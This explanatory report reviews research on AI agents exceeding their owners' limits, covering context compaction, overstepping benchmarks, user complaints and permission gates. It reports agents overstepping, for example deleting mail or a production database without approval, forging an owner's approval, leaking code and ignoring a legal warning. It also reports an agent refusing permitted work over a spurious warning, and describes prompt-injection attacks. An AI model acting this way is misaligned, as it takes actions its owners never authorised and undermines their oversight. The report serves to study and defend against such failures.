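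Agents in real sessions broke about a fifth of the instructions that the summary kept and that came up, while Chen's agents broke none. Losing an instruction could therefore make less difference in the real sessions. Of the 33 violations there, 26 involved instructions that the summary still stated, so forgetting was the smaller part of the problem, although there were also far more surviving instructions to break.

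With only 24 relevant cases, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect, so the non-significant result doesn't show that forgetting is harmless. Salle and colleagues also didn't randomly assign agents to lose or keep an instruction, whereas Chen controlled what the summary contained. Chen's evidence is stronger on whether losing a rule can cause a violation, while Salle and colleagues' is better on how often this happens in ordinary coding work.

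Mailbox clean-ups seem closer to Chen's setup, because the job is to delete mail and the forbidden action comes up at almost every step. Wang and colleagues' staged clean-up supports this. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction to wait, or 37%, almost the same as Chen's 38%. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the instruction. However, the hundred sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times with different wording, so they are weaker evidence than a hundred separate clean-ups would be.

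In one of these sessions, the summary also changed the task from making suggestions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

### The 17% figure

Wang and colleagues report that only about 17% of users' constraints survive compaction. Salle and colleagues cite this result under the test suite's earlier name, COMPINT. The current version of Wang and colleagues' paper calls the suite CONPACT and gives the same figure. That figure is correct as an average of the paper's results, but it leaves out most of what an owner would want to know.

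The average covers eight ways of compacting a conversation, each applied to ordinary chat, tool use and long research sessions. Two write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words until the text is short enough. Both lost practically every rule. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% of rules on average, while the other six methods kept 6%. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in research sessions, 88% in tool use and 7% in chat.

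The test was also difficult because each rule appeared only once, at the very start of a chat history that joined about 128 separate conversations on average. On sessions with tool calls, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of rules stated at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Calling the rule "an important constraint" helped in most cases, and so did repeating it, though the benefit levelled off after about thirty repetitions. In a separate test on 126 instructions that people had written in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

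Salle and colleagues found a much higher survival rate, 81%, in coding sessions. Those sessions used a different harness and different models, and many of the instructions described what was being built, which a summary is likely to mention. Neither 17% nor 81% is a safe guess for a particular owner's agent, because survival depends on the model, the prompt and the position of the rule. Rules about how to behave also tend to survive less often than the average suggests.

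### Pinning and re-inserting rules

A harness can keep rules out of the summary altogether. In one version, which Chen calls constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store that compaction does not touch, inserts them word for word after each compaction, and checks that the new context contains them. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the conversation.

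According to Chen, pinning works only for a rule that the harness can quote, so it does not cover wishes the owner has only implied. Chen adds that the model cannot reliably tell a real change to a pinned rule from text in the conversation falsely presented as one, and argues that changes should come through a separate trusted channel, outside the text the model reads.

The harness has to recognise a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues tested a small model that checks each user message for lasting instructions and adds any it finds to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list captured 93% of the rules on average, and the share of the agent's answers that complied rose from about 54% to more than 93%.

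The extractor did worst on limits on actions, missing about 12% of them. These limits matter most for a personal agent. It is also instructed to ignore requests that apply only to the current task and to leave out anything doubtful. Yue's limit concerned a single clean-up, so an extractor following those instructions might have skipped it. By default, the rules in the test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them much easier to recognise than a condition added to a request.

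OpenClaw re-inserts some rules too, but only from AGENTS.md. This feature already existed when OpenClaw's *fix(security): remove post-compaction audit injection message* removed a related one, which told agents to reread certain files after compaction, including one that standard workspaces do not contain. Another change, OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets the owner choose which sections the harness re-inserts. By default, the harness looks for the headings "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", and an empty list turns the feature off. In code from April, OpenClaw (2026) limits the re-inserted text to 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words.

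A limit under a heading of the owner's own, such as "Email rules", is re-inserted only if the owner adds that heading to the list. Without re-insertion it still reaches the model, because AGENTS.md is part of the system message. Re-insertion repeats the chosen sections nearer the end of the context, where Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a rule has more influence. It does not restore a limit that exists only in chat. It is unclear whether Yue's installation had the feature in February, but it would not have restored a sentence she had typed in a message.

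Re-inserting the instruction also doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. Wang and colleagues repeated their mailbox clean-up with the user's instruction restated in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted mail without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. Before compaction, with the same instruction in view, it had deleted none. This may be partly because the restated rule followed a summary that could still describe the task as deleting mail. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, then went on to delete eight emails.

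## How agents overstep limits they can still read

Restating the user's instruction did not prevent every deletion in the staged mailbox clean-up, so keeping a rule where the agent can read it is not always enough. A more serious case from July 2025 seems to show the same thing. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database after the founder had placed it under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

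Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 publicly documented incidents. In 261 of them, they judged that the system had done more or reached further than the user understood they had delegated. That count covers chatbots and image tools as well as agents, and it depends on which incidents people chose to publicise. As with Yue's agent, the later admission doesn't prove that the instruction was in the agent's context when it acted. Controlled tests can establish what was in an agent's context.

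### Authorisation contracts

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench to test whether agents stay within their owner's authorisation when no software enforces it. They collected 44 real cases of overstepping from forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, and turned each into an "authorisation contract". Each contract contains the owner's instruction, the outcomes that count as completing the task, and the actions that count as overstepping.

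In one contract, the owner asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In the run the researchers describe, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. They scored the run as both complete and overstepping because they judge the two separately.

Language models then helped turn each contract into a working task with simulated services, files and messages. The researchers made 242 variants by changing one feature of an existing task, such as its setting or how much harm the forbidden action would do, for a total of 286 tasks. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks, and one judged 94% of them well designed while the other judged all of them so.

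The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, because blocking it would test the software rather than the agent's choices. Every task can be finished without overstepping. A run continues after the agent completes the task, since the agent may overstep afterwards. The agent can ask questions of a simulated owner, played by another language model, which approves what the request covers and refuses what it doesn't. This owner replies only when contacted and never volunteers where the boundary lies.

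Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The researchers list 14 kinds, such as an old instruction that seems to apply but no longer does, an urgent item next to the one the owner asked about, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. In the two malicious kinds, an outsider writes text that either orders the forbidden action or fakes permission for it.

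The benchmark never tells the agent which action is forbidden, so it tests limits that a request implies, whereas Yue had stated hers outright. Owners depend heavily on implied limits, but the results can't show how often agents break explicit rules. Chen's sessions did use explicit rules, and no model broke one while the full conversation was in its context.

### What 6,864 runs found

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same OpenAI harness.

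Whether an agent finished its task was almost no guide to whether it stayed within its limits. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs they completed. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and had the highest overstepping rate of the four models. An owner who checks only that the work is done would miss most of these oversteps.

| Condition | Runs with overstepping |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
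| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Forbidden action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| Forbidden action does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Malicious text | 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the owner before finishing | 14.0% |
| All other runs | 21.6% |

Reasoning effort, which sets how much a model works through a problem before acting, made almost no difference on average, but its effect differed by model. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overstepping fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. An owner therefore can't assume that a higher setting makes an agent more careful about limits.

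The researchers compared 91 matched pairs of tasks in which the forbidden action did direct safety or privacy damage in only one task of each pair. The difference in how often agents took the forbidden action was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Agents don't seem to become much more cautious about an owner's limits when more is at stake.

Across 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped significantly more often when the pressure came from a stale instruction or an urgent neighbouring item than when it came from malicious text (p = 0.002). The difference ran in the same direction for all four models and all three harnesses. A likely reason is that developers train models to distrust commands planted by outsiders, and a stale instruction or an urgent item doesn't look like an attack. The malicious texts were of a familiar type, however, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often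 than the 17.6% seen here. An owner who filtered out hostile mail would still face the larger source of overstepping in these tests.

### How far the rates carry

The 19.2% is better read as a failure rate on difficult cases than as a rate for everyday use. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had overstepped, and contains a pressure to do it again. An ordinary request, such as finding last month's newsletters, usually has neither feature. The figure is useful for comparing models and conditions, but it doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim, as applied to everyday use, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised.

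The count could also be too low for those cases, because the researchers include only the actions listed in the contract and would miss an agent that overstepped in some other way. A language model did the judging and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs.

Runs lasted no more than about five minutes or 35 turns, so they would not show overstepping that develops over days or after many handovers between agents. OpenClaw was not one of the three harnesses.

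Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the owner before finishing and 21.6% of runs where they didn't. This is a correlation, because the agents chose for themselves whether to consult the owner, which they did in 31.8% of runs. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs with a consultation. But an agent that asks may already be reading the request cautiously, and a task that prompts a question may have a more obvious boundary. The simulated owner also answered every question and never tired of them, while real owners might not.

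In 313 runs, an agent overstepped and also asked the owner something. In 214 of them, it asked only after its first overstep. In the other 99, it had asked at least once beforehand and overstepped anyway. A question therefore protects the owner only if it comes early enough and concerns the right action. To find out how much asking helps, researchers would have to require it in some randomly chosen runs and compare them with the rest.

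### Written safety rules in a simulated office

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, come closer to testing the kind of text an owner might put in AGENTS.md. They gave agents 44 tasks in working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. In 24 of these tasks, a harmful action such as forwarding confidential figures earns a negative score. A program scores each run by comparing the accounts before and after it. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs on those 24 tasks that score below zero.

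The researchers ran six models from early 2026 in four harnesses, including OpenClaw, for 7,224 runs. They varied two kinds of text, a set of skills explaining how to operate each service and a list of ten rules they wrote after studying failures in a pilot. Five rules concern safety, such as verifying before destructive actions and ignoring instructions found inside documents, and five concern thoroughness, such as processing every item. The researchers switched all ten on or off together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the safety rules.

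Six combinations of harness and model ran with skills alone and with skills plus the rules:

| Harness and model | Unsafe action rate, skills only | Skills and ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48% | 33% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5 | 29% | 23% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 13% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 10% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18% | 23% |
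| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 13% |

The rate fell in four combinations and rose in two. Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in a single figure, which often spans 20 points or more.

Li and colleagues conclude that the rules counteract the danger that skills bring, and they report statistically significant effects of 27.5 points for Gemini CLI and 21.9 points for Claude Code. Those figures overstate what an owner would gain. They are interaction effects, so they also include the rules' effect on agents without skills. Before the rules were added, those agents mostly failed to find their tools and did nothing. The rules got them working, and their unsafe action rates rose from 0% to 13% in Gemini CLI and from 1% to 15% in Claude Code. For agents with skills, the rules lowered the unsafe action rate by 15 points in Gemini CLI and 8 points in Claude Code. That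 would still be worth having, but with the rules in place the six combinations broke a safety condition in 10% to 33% of runs. The tasks, like those in AuthorizationBench, were designed to bring out violations.

In one task, the agent had to update client contracts, and an email told it to check a review document first. The document contained an explicit prohibition: "Do not amend contracts until client notification is complete." Across all models and harnesses, agents changed contracts in 54 of 149 runs (36%). On OpenClaw, GLM-5 did so in 10 of 15 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of 20. Some agents may have broken the rule without ever opening the document that contained it.

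In one run, a safety rule seems to have caused the breach. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the email's instruction to check the review document and at first decided to follow it. It then reasoned that the remark was "just content in an email" and changed all five contracts. The ten rules tell the agent to treat anything inside emails and documents as data and to follow only its original task. This is meant to stop outsiders from hijacking the agent, but the model applied it to a legitimate warning from the company's own lawyers. An owner who adds a sweeping rule to AGENTS.md runs the same risk, because the model decides which cases the rule covers.

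### What users complain about

Benchmarks can't show which of these failures people run into. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out reports of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623 such reports in 4,367 posts.

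Of the 6,623 reports, 498 (7.5%) describe an agent acting outside the scope of its task. Another 276 (4.2%) describe an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) describe one asking when it should have gone ahead. A further 863 (13.0%) describe an agent ignoring an explicit instruction, the category closest to overstepping an owner's stated limit.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The posts come largely from programming communities, and people have more reason to write about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. To check this, the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had experienced. The number of users who had experienced a failure had practically no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit.

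The survey helps interpret the gap between 276 and 81. Participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale, and rated acting without permission as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, but their ratings fit the benchmark results, where most oversteps happened in runs that also delivered the requested work.

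### One breach in a thousand actions

A low failure rate can still be too high for an agent that acts all day. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a certain rule each time it acts, and each action is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 1,000 actions without a breach is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%.

A model's rule violations are generally not independent of each other, though. Suppose an owner writes, "Don't email clients without asking me", and the model takes "clients" to mean only current clients. The agent then sends a newsletter to 400 former clients without asking, and all 400 emails break the rule because of that one misreading.

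Two agents that break a rule at the same average rate can therefore behave very differently. One breaks it at random, so that most jobs of 1,000 actions contain a breach or two. The other misreads the rule in one job out of 1,000 and breaks it on every action in that job. The second agent goes wrong in far fewer jobs, but it may empty the mailbox when it does.

The benchmarks suggest that real agents lean towards the second pattern. In 37 of the 54 runs in which agents changed contracts, they changed all five, as you would expect if an agent judged the rule once and then carried on. Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one overstep, but only 24.3% did. This comparison assumes that the sample's overstepping rate was close to the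 overall rate, but a gap that large suggests that the same agents were failing repeatedly on the same tasks.

This affects how much an owner can learn from a trial period. If breaches were independent, 3,000 actions without one would be evidence, at the 95% level, that the rate was below one in 1,000. But if the model settles on a reading of its instructions at the start of each job, and the 3,000 actions made up three jobs, the owner has seen only three independent samples. This may have been true of Yue's weeks with a small test inbox, where the agent could have handled many messages without meeting the situation that made it fail.

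### Whether newer models will do better

Models may get better at keeping to limits. Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about agents failing to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31.4% of all reported failures to 20.7% over 18 months, and they suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. This is weak evidence, because the share also falls when other complaints increase, and complaints about agents running on without progress or wasting resources did increase.

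The choice of model strongly affects how often an agent oversteps its limits. The best configuration in AuthorizationBench overstepped less than half as often as the worst. In one ClawsBench task, a document contained a planted comment with an instruction to delete a section. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the instruction in 9 of 10 runs in Gemini CLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Switching models could help an owner more than rewriting AGENTS.md.

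Choosing which model to switch to is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the planted comment every time but changed the contracts in 9 of its 20 runs. On OpenClaw, with skills and rules, it completed more ordinary tasks than any of the other five models but tied for the highest unsafe action rate, at 23%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 7%, partly because it refused to work in 39 runs over a warning about the test system's login settings. In AuthorizationBench, too, the configurations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within the tasks' limits.

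Neither benchmark compares successive versions of the same model, so they can't show how quickly compliance is improving. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model than those they tested, to help write the tasks and judge the runs, but they didn't test it as an agent. Its rate might be lower than 10.5%.

Even a large improvement would leave some risk for an agent that runs continuously. If the rate in the earlier calculation fell tenfold, to one breach in 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 actions would drop from 63% to about 10%. Over 10,000 actions, it would be 63% again. An OpenClaw agent taking one action per half-hourly heartbeat would reach 10,000 actions in about seven months.

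## Permission rules checked before a tool runs

A permission gate applies the same test to every tool call, no matter how many the agent has made. It protects the owner only if the limit can be written as a test and the test runs wherever the agent could take the restricted action.

### From tool call to result

A tool call to clean up mail might consist of the tool name "mail", the action "trash" and a list of message numbers. Before running it, the harness compares the name, and sometimes the arguments, with the owner's rules. The result is "allow", "deny" or, if the owner has to decide, "ask".

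After a denial, the harness sends the model a short message in place of the tool's result, ideally with the reason. The model reads it on the next pass through the loop and can propose something else. Without a reason, it might repeat the same call.

Rules that match only a tool's name are easy to write but coarse. For a finer limit, the owner or a developer can write a hook, which is their own code that the harness runs at a fixed point. OpenClaw has one for the moment just before a tool runs. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, it receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can block the call with a reason, require the owner's approval, or change the arguments. A hook for a mail tool could work like this:

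```
before a call to the mail tool:
    if the action is "search" or "read":
        allow
    if the action is "trash":
        if the call does not list its messages, or lists more than 20:
            deny: "List the messages, at most 20 per call."
        otherwise:
            ask the owner, showing each sender and subject
    for any other action:
        deny: "No rule permits this action."
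```

The size test comes before the approval request, so the owner is never asked to approve 300 deletions at once. The last line covers actions that nobody thought of when writing the hook. Archiving is one of them, so the agent can't archive anything until the owner adds a rule for it.

### The February request with a gate in place

Suppose Yue's agent could reach her mailbox only through this tool. She asks it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and the hook allows the searches, twenty messages at a time. Compaction then removes her instruction to wait, as she believes actually happened. The model proposes a call to trash everything older than 15 February except the messages on its keep list. The hook denies the call because it contains a date instead of a list of messages.

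The model receives the reason and may try again with a list of twenty messages. The harness now holds the call, and Yue sees the sender and subject of each message on her phone. OpenClaw blocks the call if she refuses or if this kind of approval request times out. With the hook, the agent would have needed her approval to delete anything.

The hook does not restore Yue's original request, though. The model might still treat clearing the inbox as its job, and Yue might approve a batch without reading it closely. The cap also applies to each call separately, so fifteen approved calls could trash 300 messages. The hook would have to keep a count between calls to limit the total.

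The example depends on the agent using the mail tool. Yue's screenshots show mostly shell commands, and a hook written for a mail tool does not run when the agent calls the shell. Any rules she had set for the shell would have applied to those commands instead.

### OpenClaw's tool lists and shell modes

OpenClaw has one group of settings for which tools the model can call and another for what the shell tool may run. OpenClaw's *Configuration* covers the tool settings. The owner chooses a profile, such as "messaging" or "coding", that sets the starting tools, and then adds individual tools or groups to an allow list or a deny list. If a tool is on both lists, the model can't call it. Without a profile, all the core tools remain available.

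These lists work on whole tools, so an owner can take away the message tool but can't use the lists to permit messages to one person and forbid them to another. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent that has the message tool can send messages across conversations and messaging services unless the owner restricts this. An agent that takes instructions on Telegram could therefore write to someone on WhatsApp if both are connected.

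For shell commands, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five modes:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | It never runs |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on the owner's list; otherwise the harness refuses it |
| ask | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise the owner decides |
| auto | It runs if it is on the list; otherwise an automatic reviewer allows it, refuses it or refers it to the owner |
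| full | It runs without ordinary approval requests |

By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the owner's own computer with no approval step, which is equivalent to the "full" setting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives a stricter default, "deny", only for a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. OpenClaw's developers call running without approvals "YOLO mode", and the same page advises owners to prefer allow lists where possible.

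The developers' security overview sounds more reassuring. It describes the defaults as conservative and adds, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". The defaults it goes on to describe concern who can connect to the agent and who can message it, and they do little about an agent that misreads its owner. There is a case for the permissive setting, since an agent that waits for approval before each new command can't do much while its owner sleeps. But an owner who reads only the overview could easily assume that shell commands need approval.

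It's unclear whether Yue's installation had the same default. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* states that running without prompts is "now the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". The word "now" suggests the default was different before, but the page gives no date for the change.

In "ask" mode, OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and the folder it will run in. If the command runs a script that changes between approval and launch, the harness refuses to run it. If no connected app can display the approval request, the harness refuses the command by default.

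Scheduled jobs need separate treatment because the owner may be asleep when they run. OpenClaw sends their approval requests only to connected approval apps, so that an hourly job doesn't fill the owner's chat with requests. If no such app is connected, the harness denies the command at once. An owner can give a job lasting permission for one exact command, but the permission lapses if anyone changes the command or substantially edits the job.

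### What changed after February 2026

Gruber and Hilgert's analysis shows that OpenClaw had approval requests for shell commands in February. Version 2026.3.28, which ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw v2026.3.28* (2026) dates to 29 March, extended them to plugins, which are add-on programs for the harness. The release notes, reproduced in *npm openclaw 2026.3.28* (2026), describe this as an addition to the hook that runs before a tool call. The owner can answer through buttons in Telegram, for example, or by typing a command in any connected channel. The "ask" line in the mail hook above therefore became possible about five weeks after Yue's post.

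According to OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, a request waits two minutes for an answer by default and ten at most, after which the harness blocks the call. The harness also blocks the call if the answer is malformed or isn't one of the options offered. Plugin developers could once specify whether an unanswered request should count as permission, but the harness now ignores that setting. "Allow always" applies only to the current call unless the plugin's code saves the choice, so an owner who selects it may receive the same request again.

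Until version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw had two ways to run commands on other devices that the owner had paired with it. According to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31* (2026), the developers removed the duplicate, so these commands always go through the shell tool and its rules. OpenClaw also tightened the fallback for requests that nobody can see. A May copy of its *Exec approvals* lists "full" among the defaults, so such a command would run. By July, OpenClaw had changed the default to "deny".

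OpenClaw version 2026.8.1 narrowed the "always allow" option for shell commands. An owner who selects it now approves one exact command in one folder. Lasting approvals saved by earlier versions stop working after the upgrade, and the owner has to grant them again.

NVIDIA has also introduced NemoClaw, a policy layer for OpenClaw. Like OpenClaw's own settings, it should be judged by which actions pass through it and whether the agent can change its rules.

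### Hooks and rules in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, combines hooks with rules that need no programming. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness runs hooks first. A hook can deny a call or pass it on. If the hook returns "allow", the harness still checks the owner's deny and ask rules. Calls that remain undecided after these steps can go to a function that the developer of the surrounding application wrote.

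OpenClaw limits hooks similarly. Its hooks can veto a call, but they can't bypass the approval rules for shell commands or give the model a tool that is withheld in the settings. In both harnesses, then, a faulty hook may fail to stop something, but it shouldn't be able to cancel a denial that the owner has set elsewhere, which matters when owners install hooks written by strangers.

The harnesses differ in how much an owner can do without writing code. Claude Code has rules that ask for approval as well as rules that deny. OpenClaw's general tool lists can only allow or deny, so adding an approval step to a mail tool generally takes a plugin. OpenClaw's hooks can also rewrite a call's arguments, so a hook could turn a permitted request into a forbidden one. People who run OpenClaw for others also have an allow list of tools and actions that the harness checks after all hooks have finished.

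### Four checks on an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where an agent with a gate was safer and also completed more of its tasks. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a written company policy. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids, so the agent, much like Yue's, has a written rule and a tool that works regardless of it.

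The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In 78% of its failures, the booking database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The researchers then added four checks, each a short function that reads the database and the proposed tool call but changes nothing. The checks block cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read.

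With the checks, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, over 50 tasks with five runs each. The researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen new runs per task and got almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. It would be expected to succeed five times out of five on 8% of tasks without the checks and on 26% with them.

The checks could help only on tasks where they refused a call, so the researchers separated those tasks from the rest. On the 26 tasks with at least one refusal, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. The average gain across all 50 tasks was about 12.4 points (0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0), and the tasks with refusals account for about 10 of them.

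The checks raise the success rate because the benchmark counts a run as a failure if a forbidden change spoils the final database. When a check refuses the change, the database stays intact and the agent can still find the right answer. Similarly, an agent that wrongly empties its owner's inbox has failed to clean it up. The benefit disappears when the tools already enforce the rules. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools do this, runs with similar checks succeeded 37 times out of 64, compared with 40 without them, a difference that could be chance.

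In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In the configurations the researchers compared, agents with the checks handled this correctly 16 times out of 16, and agents without them did so at most once in 16. The check reads the booking record, so the customer's story doesn't affect it.

### When a check is wrong

The researchers compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task and found that the checks varied widely in quality. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were justified, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals blocked changes that the agent should have made. Both checks were simple, exact pieces of code, but code applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a good one.

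Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation check produced almost all of the 12-point gain, but their other test supports this less clearly. When they removed that check from a set of five, success fell by only 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. The other checks probably weren't helping, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the cancellation check alone.

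The agent also doesn't learn from a refusal what to do instead. In one task it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still attempted forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs, and the same four checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result comes from an unrepeated experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute worse results on three tasks to the checks, which they had chosen using the weaker model.

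The researchers wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. They didn't test whether a more forceful written instruction would have achieved as much. If a check crashed, the harness let the call through. This keeps a bug from blocking legitimate work, but it would suit a personal agent badly, because an owner who wants a limit to hold should prefer a harness that blocks any call it can't check.

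### Compiling written policy into checks

Someone has to write the checks, and most owners aren't programmers. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to translate a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then enforces. All three work at the company Corners and tested the system on the same airline and retail policies.

The system first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, choosing each rule's condition from a fixed list (for example, "the ticket is basic economy") and its tools from those that exist. It does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that most of the attempts agree on. This is the only step that uses a language model. A program then tests whether each remaining rule could work, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't.

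That testing step was essential, because 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail rules (13%) had a structural defect. The model turned a sentence requiring the retail agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation into a rule blocking every tool until authentication. This included the tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have begun. An airline rule would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight. After removing duplicates and defective rules, the system kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

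Some faults don't show up in a rule's structure. For a telecoms company, the system translated "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the opposite of what the clause meant. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recordings of an agent that had worked without it. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent made in successful runs. An owner could test a new rule in a similar way by checking which of last month's actions it would have stopped.

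### What the compiled rules achieved

To measure violations, the researchers checked each run afterward against a separate set of hand-written rules, so the measurement did not depend on the compiled rules being tested. The agent used an open model small enough to run on a company's own computers.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
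| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in completed tasks is statistically significant on a single run, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four runs of the same task.

In the airline test, the gated agent also made a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The benchmark often counts a run as a success when the agent changes nothing. When the researchers switched to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the gated agent made 28 changes in 250 runs and still completed 46.8% of them, so at least 89 of its 117 successes must have involved no change. An owner who wants the mail sorted can't count on a similar result, because sorting it requires the agent to make changes.

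The gate handles approval in a way that is useful for personal agents. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an approval that the agent writes itself, as in one of Wang and colleagues' staged clean-ups, would not count. Each approval also works only once, so a "yes" to one change doesn't authorise the next.

The alternative is to have another language model review each tool call. In Yu and colleagues' reconstruction of such a system, the reviewing model made the test conversations take 74% longer, while the compiled rules took microseconds per decision. A reviewing model could cover clauses that code can't express, but it would bring back the uncertainty that a gate is supposed to remove.

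The gate sometimes sharply reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Yu and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text to redirect an agent working in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service or office. In the bank, the gate cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the Slack workspace, repairing one faulty rule stopped the remaining successful attacks, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

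The main cause was a rule against acting on any person or account that the user hasn't named. The rule stops an attacker from redirecting a payment, but it also stops the agent from paying a bill when the account number appears only on the bill. Personal agents constantly handle tasks like this. For example, an agent under that rule could not carry out the request "Reply to whoever asked about Saturday" because the user hasn't named the recipient.

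AgentDojo also has no written policies, so the researchers wrote them, in some cases knowing what the attacks targeted. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than the airline and retail results about policies that other people write. Even in the bank, the gate allowed some harm that the policy did not forbid. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the payment the attacker requested to a payee already in the account's history.

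### Limits that no program can test

Every rule in these experiments came from a policy with fairly exact clauses, but some policies are less exact. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), by the IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo, places each policy on two scales, one for how precisely it is defined and one for how firmly its enforcement mechanism holds. "Remove social security numbers" has an exact definition, and a program that searches for the number pattern can enforce it firmly. "Don't flatter the user" has no exact definition, and the available ways to enforce it work only some of the time.

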